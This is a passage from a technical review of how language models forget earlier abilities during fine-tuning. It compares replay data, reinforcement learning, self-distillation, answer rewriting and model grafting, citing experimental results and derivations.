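At a 1% budget, fresh answers reduced forgetting and raised final accuracy compared with the original answers. At 10%, they still reduced forgetting, but final accuracy was slightly lower. The figures imply that average accuracy just after learning each task was about 66.5% with fresh answers and 67.3% with the original ones, so the model trained on fresh answers had learned slightly less.

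The low-scoring answers in the last row caused more forgetting than the original answers, even though the model wrote them, so a model's own answers are not always good replay data. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the model already assigns high probability to most good answers, so training on them barely changes the weights, while less probable answers change them more. Low-scoring answers are also often wrong, which could itself cause forgetting, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

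On-Policy Replay needs stored prompts, which may contain private information, and a way to score the model's answers. For most of these tasks, scoring requires the correct answers, which the researcher could replay directly. A second version needs no correct answers because it scores each answer by the average log probability the model gives its tokens. At a 1% budget, this version did almost as well overall, with an accuracy of 65.1% and backward transfer of −2.08. But on one set of arithmetic problems it scored 59.6%, compared with 67.7% for the main version, because the model gave some wrong answers a high probability.

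*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) describes a method that avoids training on such mistakes. The method generates examples of old tasks from a few real ones, but uses them only to check each weight change for the new task. If a change would raise the loss on the generated examples, the method shrinks it. A wrong answer in those examples can therefore slow learning, but cannot teach the model the mistake. In tests on a small Qwen model, using the generated examples this way preserved more old answers than replaying them in training.

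### How much replay is enough?

Adding a small amount of real or generated text often greatly reduces forgetting, although studies measure the amount differently. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model does not forget its pretraining set when 1% of the fine-tuning mixture is real pretraining data. In Bansal and Sanghavi's experiment, adding generated samples equal to 10% of the new data kept the general score at 27.6. Adding twice as many generated samples as new examples gave a general score of 27.8 but lowered the mathematics score from 28.4 to 22.5.

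Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on simple reasoning puzzles while replaying real educational web text. They tested replay shares from 5% to 25% and found little benefit beyond 5% to 10%. But no practical share of web text protected the model's ability to solve mathematics word problems until they added some mathematics to it.

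The range of the replayed text can therefore matter more than its quantity. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compared two replay sets of about the same size and found less forgetting with the one that covered more facts. The right share of replayed text also depends on how much weight the loss gives each replayed example. Shi and colleagues used as many replayed examples as new ones, but gave the replay loss a quarter of the weight.

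Replay doesn't have to slow new learning. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying general web text helped small models learn a new subject. In the best case, it helped as much as having 1.87 times as many examples of that subject. In models with eight billion parameters, replay improved success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

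### A released model that mixes real and generated replay

Jupiter-N is a publicly released model with 120 billion parameters. Locai Labs made it by fine-tuning NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super to improve its Welsh, its knowledge of British culture and its use of a computer's command line. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes three sets of replay data:

- 8,200 answers that the original Nemotron wrote to general prompts
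- 2,060 longer pieces of reasoning, also written by Nemotron
- 15,000 conversations from Nemotron's original training data, which NVIDIA has published

Together these make up about 22% of the training examples, but only about 10% of the tokens, because the command-line examples are very long. The fine-tuned model scored 61.3% on a Welsh knowledge test, up from 56.0%, and 52.7% on command-line tasks, up from 43.6%. It scored 94.0% on mathematics word problems, compared with 93.6% before.

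The report includes no 120-billion-parameter version trained without replay, so it is unclear how much replay contributed. The training also used LoRA and a low learning rate, which may have limited forgetting on their own. Trials on a four-billion-parameter model give some indication, although settings other than replay also changed between runs. Fine-tuning without generated replay lowered the model's instruction-following score from 88.7 to 86.1 and its mathematics score from 85.8 to 81.7. With generated replay, the instruction-following score was 88.2 and the mathematics score was 81.1. Drayson saw the remaining gap in instruction following as a reason to add some of the original data.

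### Rare knowledge

Free sampling can miss rare topics. More samples would help, but even the exact KL divergence gives rare knowledge little weight. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's documents is in Welsh, and fine-tuning makes each of them $e^{50}$ times less likely, so that the model practically never writes Welsh. This adds only about 50/10,000 = 0.005 to the KL divergence, which a small improvement on the new task could outweigh.

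Common sampling shortcuts make the problem worse. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling allows only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach $p$. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the correct token for a rare fact is often among those cut off. Sun and colleagues used top-k sampling with $k = 20$, and Bansal and Sanghavi used top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$, so their replay could leave out correct but unlikely answers. Cutting off tokens also makes the link between next-token loss and the KL divergence only approximate.

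The full KL penalty partly fixes this because it compares the probabilities of all tokens at each position, including those the sample did not use. It can therefore protect an unlikely answer to a common question, but not the answer to a question that never comes up in the replayed text. Researchers who know that Welsh or mathematics matters can prompt the old model for it or add real examples, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues did with mathematics. This doesn't help with abilities that nobody thought to ask for, which a standard set of tests is also likely to miss.

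## Does it matter which model wrote the new training data?

Which model wrote the new training data often matters, because a model usually has to change less to learn answers it might have written itself. But answers from an out-of-date copy of the model can cause as much forgetting as answers from a different model.

The last section mostly covered using a language model's own text in place of old data, while this one covers using generated answers as the new training data. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that a stronger model wrote, which are called off-policy data. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own answers, which are called on-policy data. The model writes several answers to each question, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the better answers more likely.

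Most of the experiments below use a version called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If two of eight answers are correct, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each correct answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

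### Reinforcement learning usually forgets less

*RL's Razor* compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, on chemistry, and on choosing software tools for requests. For supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached.

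With reinforcement learning, scores on six general tests hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning could match those improvements only by lowering the general scores, most sharply in mathematics. A robot model trained to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers. When language models were fine-tuned on chemistry, the trade-off was much the same whether they had 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters.

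In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found a similar difference in Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning. The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama, in percentage points. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the new task, and the drop is the average fall on other tasks, including two safety tests.

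| New task | Supervised: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Number puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Besides the source of its answers, GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways. It often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and it makes wrong answers less likely as well as correct ones more likely. Neither seems to be the main reason for the difference in forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and found much the same trade-off, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The main experiments in *RL's Razor* used no KL penalty.

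*RL's Razor* compared four methods on chemistry to test the role of wrong answers. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's correct answers behaved like GRPO. A method that used another model's wrong answers as bad examples behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore seems to come from the on-policy data.

Robots can also learn a series of tasks this way. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, took a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained it on one task after another with GRPO and LoRA, with no special protection against forgetting. The table shows final success and average forgetting on three sets of simulated tasks:

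| | No special protection: success (%) / forgetting (points) | EWC: success (%) / forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks | 81.2 / 0.3 | 66.1 / 0.7 |
| Object tasks | 93.2 / 1.0 | 82.6 / 0.1 |
| Long tasks | 89.8 / −2.4 | 86.6 / 0.8 |

The robot forgot almost nothing even without EWC, the weight penalty described earlier, and adding EWC mostly made it learn less. On-policy data was only part of the reason for the low forgetting. Forgetting rose significantly when Hu and colleagues removed the large pretrained model, LoRA or on-policy reinforcement learning while keeping the other two.

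### Many correct answers, some closer than others

Many questions have more than one correct answer, and the original model finds some of them more likely than others. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. There are many ways to make it always right:

| | Method A | Method B | Wrong | KL divergence from new to old |
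|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Remove wrong answers and rescale | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Copy an expert who always uses B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The distribution in the second row has the lowest divergence of any that is always correct. Reinforcement learning tends towards it because the model learns from its own sampled answers. The model produces method A three times as often as method B, so training reinforces A more often. *RL's Razor* proves that, under strict conditions, this kind of training ends at the correct distribution closest to the starting one. Real neural networks don't meet those conditions, so the proof helps explain why training tends towards that distribution but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

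The researchers tested whether this distance predicts forgetting in a network small enough to train to completion many times. They first trained it on pictures of digits and clothing, and then only on the digits. In the digit task, any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Supervised training used one arbitrary choice of correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. They then measured how much the network had forgotten about clothing.

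The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original network's outputs to the new network's, measured on the digits. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), compared with at most 58% for measures of weight change and 55% for changes in internal features. In the language models, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation.

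This comparison uses only the new task, so a developer could calculate it without any old data, unlike the KL penalties in the last section. It is less clear why a change on digits should predict forgetting about clothing, and the researchers say they have no mechanism to explain it.

Two further tests suggest that the target answers matter more than the training algorithm. In the digit task, supervised training used the correct label distribution calculated to be closest to the original network's predictions. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the other test, supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

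### Answers from an out-of-date copy

A simple remedy would be to let the original model answer every question, keep its correct answers and fine-tune on those. In the example above, this would produce 75% method A and 25% method B, exactly the closest correct distribution. Chen and colleagues tried it, and the models still forgot a great deal. The table shows results for two small models that trained on general knowledge questions:

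| Source of the answers | Llama 1B: drop (points) / KL | Qwen 1.5B: drop (points) / KL |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 34.6 / 39.3 | 14.0 / 3.0 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 28.9 / 48.4 | 11.9 / 9.2 |
| The current model, with GRPO | 0.3 / 4.1 | 0.5 / 0.4 |

Training on the original model's answers caused slightly more forgetting than training on the larger model's, despite a lower KL divergence on the new task. Across all the models, methods and tasks in this comparison, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. KL divergence therefore helps predict forgetting, but much less accurately here than in the digit experiment.

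The failure may come from repeated training on a small, fixed set of answers, though Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The original model wrote only five answers to each question, and the researchers removed the wrong ones. Training can make the remaining answers very likely at the expense of other correct answers the model might have written. The digit experiment avoided this problem because the researchers could calculate the probability of every label.

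When the latest version of the model wrote new answers before each pass through the questions, supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded its usual accuracy on the new task and caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. Fine-tuning on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked nearly as well as GRPO. Developers may therefore not need to generate new answers at every training step.

A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting when the models trained on their original answers. But they then learned less of the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

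### A theory with two kinds of behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model whose outputs are a mixture of old and new behaviour:

$$q_\beta(y)=\beta\,q_{\text{old}}(y)+(1-\beta)\,q_{\text{new}}(y)$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of old behaviour. For example, $\beta$ would be 0.7 if the model wrote English 70% of the time and Spanish the other 30%. Suppose the two kinds of output never overlap and training uses only new examples, drawn from a distribution $p_{\text{new}}$. The model gives each new example a probability of $(1-\beta)\,q_{\text{new}}(y)$, because the old part of the mixture never produces it. The KL divergence that training reduces is therefore

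$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{new}}}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{(1-\beta)\,q_{\text{new}}(y)}\right]=\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}})$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\beta$. The first term is 0.69 when half the outputs are old, 0.11 when a tenth are, and zero when none are. Training therefore drives $\beta$ to zero, even if the model already produces both kinds of behaviour perfectly, because old behaviour reduces the probability left for the new examples.

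Replay changes this. If a share $\lambda$ of the training examples are old, the part of the loss that depends on $\beta$ is

$$-\lambda\ln\beta-(1-\lambda)\ln(1-\beta)$$

Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of training examples that show the old behaviour, and $\beta$ the probability that the model shows it. The slope of the loss with respect to $\beta$ is $-\lambda/\beta+(1-\lambda)/(1-\beta)$, which is zero when $\beta=\lambda$. If 10% of the examples are old, the trained model will show the old behaviour 10% of the time.

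Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduces the divergence in the other direction, from the model to a target. In this theory, the target contains a share $\alpha$ of old behaviour. If the model already produces each kind of behaviour correctly, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\beta\,\|\,p_\alpha)=\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

This is smallest at $\beta=\alpha$, so the model keeps the old behaviour, which the target already contained. Supervised training on the same mixed target would also end at $\beta=\alpha$, by the replay calculation above. If the target contained no old behaviour, the reverse divergence would be infinite for any $\beta$ above zero. So in this theory, the direction of the KL divergence doesn't explain why the old share survives.

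In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best model is a reweighted version of the original, so the training target includes the old behaviour. But there was little forgetting in the experiments even without a KL penalty, so this theory is only part of the explanation.

The theory also leaves out prompts. A model that always writes Spanish when asked for Spanish has not forgotten English. The theory describes what happens when the new behaviour spreads to requests for the old one. This may be why a small share of replay can work much better than the formula predicts. With 1% replay, the formula predicts that only 1% of the old behaviour remains, but Bethune and colleagues found that 1% real pretraining data was enough to prevent a model from forgetting its pretraining set.

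The direction can still affect what happens during training. Chen and colleagues simulated a model with separate bell curves for old and new behaviour, in which the new curve had to move to a new position. Supervised training took probability from the old curve to cover the gap, and the old curve's overlap with its target fell by 0.12. Training on the model's own samples (on-policy training) moved the new curve and left the old one almost unchanged, but it also began to cause forgetting when the new curve had farther to move. In a simpler simulation with only one bell curve, on-policy training forgot slightly more than supervised training, with losses of 0.70 and 0.64 respectively.

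### Self-distillation from a demonstration

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but developers often have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed a way to learn from such examples with on-policy data. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model as both student and teacher:

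1. Give the student a question, and have it write an answer.
2. Give the teacher the same question together with an expert's answer.
3. At each position in the student's answer, compare the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token.
4. Train the student to move its probabilities towards the teacher's.

In theory, the loss is the KL divergence from student to teacher:

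$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the expert's answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi$ is the teacher. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the opposite direction, from teacher to student, at each token. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

The teacher is prompted to write its own response, so it does not simply repeat the expert's answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 42% of the tool-use questions correctly without an expert's answer and 100% with one. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' answers.

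The researchers then trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn. With SDFT, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, while with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill got worse once training moved to the next. Fine-tuning on answers the teacher had written in advance worked better than fine-tuning on the experts' answers but not as well as SDFT, so the teacher's quality did not account for all of the benefit.

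SDFT can also preserve a model's lengthy reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions with short expert answers reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT instead raised accuracy to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens.

SDFT depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. It did not work well for teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that did not already use it. Student models also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", which made sense only for the teacher. Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

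### When self-distillation forgets more

Six months later, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, reported severe forgetting with a closely related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, the teacher's prompt can contain a correct solution or feedback on the student's attempt. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

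SDPO learned the first two subjects faster than GRPO. It raised mathematics accuracy from 32.71% to 56.42%, while GRPO reached 44.67%. In science, SDPO reached 65.70% and GRPO reached 56.39%. But by the end of the sequence, SDPO had lost almost all of its gain in mathematics, where its accuracy fell to 34.38%. Its tool-use accuracy was 9.93%, compared with 48.90% for the original model. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

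SDPO's learning rate was ten times as high as GRPO's, which weakens the comparison because earlier experiments showed that a higher learning rate can cause much more forgetting on its own. Wang and colleagues took the learning rates from the paper that introduced SDPO and did not compare the two methods across a range of rates. Their results show that on-policy data alone do not prevent forgetting, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from self-distillation itself.

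How the teacher is updated also matters. The SDPO model above had a frozen teacher. In another version, the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, and the model collapsed to near-zero accuracy after the third subject. The teacher could pick up the student's mistakes and return them to the student as targets. When the model trained only on mathematics, it reached 34.38% accuracy with this teacher. Updating the teacher every ten steps instead, by a similar total amount, raised accuracy to 55.00%.

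Wang and colleagues also explain why a good teacher can move the student farther than necessary. In the earlier example with two correct methods, suppose the teacher's prompt contains a solution by method B. The teacher might then use B 90% of the time and A 10%. It would always be right, but its KL divergence from the original model would be 1.87, compared with 0.92 for the correct distribution closest to that model. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra divergence, here 0.95, equals the divergence from the teacher's distribution to the one closest to the original model with the same success rate.

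The proof doesn't show that the extra divergence causes extra forgetting. Wang and colleagues assume it does, based on the link between KL divergence and forgetting in *RL's Razor*, but that link was much weaker in experiments by Chen and colleagues. Forgetting also depended on how similar the tasks were, and was often worst at intermediate similarity. *iSDFT* (2026) makes a related criticism of SDFT, describing it as the choice that most favours plasticity because the student has to match the teacher completely.

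### Rewriting an expert's answers

Another approach keeps ordinary supervised fine-tuning but changes the answers used for training. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, rewrite each expert answer until it resembles something the model would have written. The target is the model's own distribution, restricted to answers that match the expert's content. For a mathematics problem, a match could mean that the answer uses information from the expert's solution and reaches the correct result. For a fact, another language model judges whether the content is the same.

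In the earlier example, the target would again be 75% method A and 25% method B, but the rewriting can start from an expert's answer that the model would hardly ever produce. The method proposes a new version $x'$ of the current answer $x$ and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\frac{p(x')\,\kappa(x\mid x')}{p(x)\,\kappa(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

Here $p$ is the original model's probability for an answer, and $\kappa(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current answer is $x$. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the method always accepts a version that is twice as likely as the current answer under that model, and accepts one that is half as likely half the time. In theory, no step increases the KL divergence from the rewritten answers to the original model. The practical version is approximate, because exact sampling would require generating whole answers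 too many times.

A model trained on the rewritten chemistry answers scored higher on new chemistry questions than models trained on the original answers or by self-distillation. It also kept more of its earlier performance on general knowledge and mathematics.

These results are hard to reconcile with the severe forgetting that Chen and colleagues found when models trained on their own original answers. Both papers used a fixed training set aimed at the same closest distribution, but their models, tasks and training settings differed, and neither compares the two kinds of data directly.

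### Merging and grafting

A developer can also leave the answers unchanged and apply only part of the resulting weight change. Model merging does this by moving the original weights part of the way towards the fine-tuned ones:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{post}}+\lambda\,(\theta'_{\text{post}}-\theta_{\text{post}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{post}}$ is the finished model, $\theta'_{\text{post}}$ is the same model after fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. When Wang and colleagues moved their mathematics model halfway back to its original weights, its score on a difficult science test rose from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%. Its score on a logic test rose from 74.5% to 76.4%, still well below the original 81.6%.

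Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, found that merging removed the advantage that self-distillation had over supervised fine-tuning in their tests. They then proposed a further change called grafting, which learns the update on an earlier checkpoint, or saved version, of the model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{post}}+\lambda\,M(\theta_{\text{donor-ft}}-\theta_{\text{donor}})$$

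The donor, $\theta_{\text{donor}}$, is the earlier checkpoint, and $\theta_{\text{donor-ft}}$ is the donor after fine-tuning on the new data. Subtracting $\theta_{\text{donor}}$ from $\theta_{\text{donor-ft}}$ gives the update. The optional mask $M$ uses the same Fisher information as EWC to remove the parts of the update most likely to affect old abilities.

The researchers illustrate why an earlier checkpoint might help with a model that has two experts, A for old tasks and B for new ones. A gate decides how much each contributes. Suppose the gate sends a share $\varepsilon$ of a new-task input to expert A:

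$$\hat y=\varepsilon\,w_A^\top x+(1-\varepsilon)\,w_B^\top x$$

The gradient for each expert is proportional to its share, so

$$\frac{\|\text{gradient for A}\|}{\|\text{gradient for B}\|}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the gate sends 10% of inputs to expert A, A receives a ninth as much of the update as B. At 40%, it receives two thirds as much. The argument assumes that later training on old tasks makes the gate send more inputs to A, so fine-tuning the finished model would disturb A more than fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint. Real language models aren't divided this cleanly, but Wu and colleagues found that grafting put a smaller share of its importance-weighted changes into the most sensitive 1% of weights than direct fine-tuning did.

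They also tested different donors for OLMo-3, a model whose developers released many of its checkpoints. The base model, saved after pretraining, worked better as a donor than any checkpoint from the later stages of training. Checkpoints from earlier in pretraining worked even better, although going further back did not always help.

In the main mathematics tests, the donor was the base version of Qwen3. The new data came from several sources:

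- **Another model.** DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote solutions to problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 16 attempts. Grafting beat both supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation on new problems and on older mathematics tests. With the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, grafting and supervised fine-tuning both beat self-distillation.
- **The model's own successes.** Qwen3-1.7B made up to 32 attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept one correct solution. Grafting learned new problems about as well as supervised fine-tuning, but scored about eight points higher on the older tests.
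- **A copy with the answers.** A copy of Qwen3-1.7B saw the reference solutions and learned to write reasoning that the original model would find likely. Grafting on this text improved performance on both new and older problems, while supervised fine-tuning made both worse.

Grafting was also about ten times as fast as self-distillation, because the model did not have to write answers during training.

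These results do not settle the dispute over on-policy data. The older tests were also competition mathematics, so they partly measured whether the new skill carried over to similar problems. They did not test whether the model had forgotten how to write code or follow instructions. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning either.

The self-distillation method also differed from SDFT. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the model saw the solution while writing its practice answers, which makes them less like what it would write on its own. In SDFT, the student writes its answers without seeing the solution. Grafting also needs an earlier checkpoint, which many developers do not release.

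### Knowledge the model lacks

With on-policy data, a model that cannot produce a correct answer has no successful attempts to learn from. In GRPO, if all eight answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward, so $A_i$ is zero for each and the model learns nothing from that question. Even with groups of 64 answers, a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts would produce at least one correct answer in only about 6% of groups.

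More attempts can help a model solve a hard mathematics problem, because it may have the necessary skills but rarely combine them correctly. They are little use for a new fact. A model trained before an earthquake can only guess which regions the earthquake affected. That information has to come from a document, an expert's answer or another model.

Self-distillation supplies it through the teacher's prompt, but the direction of the KL divergence then matters a great deal. Suppose the correct next token is the name of a town. The student gives it a probability of 0.0001, and the teacher, which has the relevant article in its prompt, gives it 0.99. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, the gradients for the town's score are:

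| Direction of KL divergence | Gradient |
|---|---|
| From student to teacher | −0.0014 |
| From teacher to student | −0.99 |

Both raise the score, but the second is about 700 times as strong. The first weights each token by the student's own probability, so it has little effect on an answer the student hardly ever gives. The same weighting also makes it conservative, which can help protect old behaviour.

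Wu and colleagues saw the effect when they taught Qwen3-1.7B 1,125 facts about an invented world. With self-distillation, the model learned far more facts when the training loss used KL divergence from teacher to student than from student to teacher. Even with the better direction, it learned fewer facts than with supervised fine-tuning, but it kept almost all of its mathematical ability. With supervised fine-tuning, it learned nearly all the facts but got worse at mathematics. With grafting and the mask, it learned 99.5% of the facts and scored at least as well on mathematics as the original model.

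The setup of this test helped grafting. Every method also trained on 1,533 mathematics solutions, which could act as replay, and the grafting mask used the model's answers to similar mathematics problems to decide which parts of the update to remove. Grafting may therefore have protected mathematics much better than abilities that neither set of problems covered.

Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters from 2025. After SDFT, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, the scores were 98% and 80%. Training on the articles alone gave 9% on the direct questions. The larger model may explain part of the difference from the invented-world test. SDFT relies on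 the model's ability to learn from its prompt, and it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a three-billion-parameter model.
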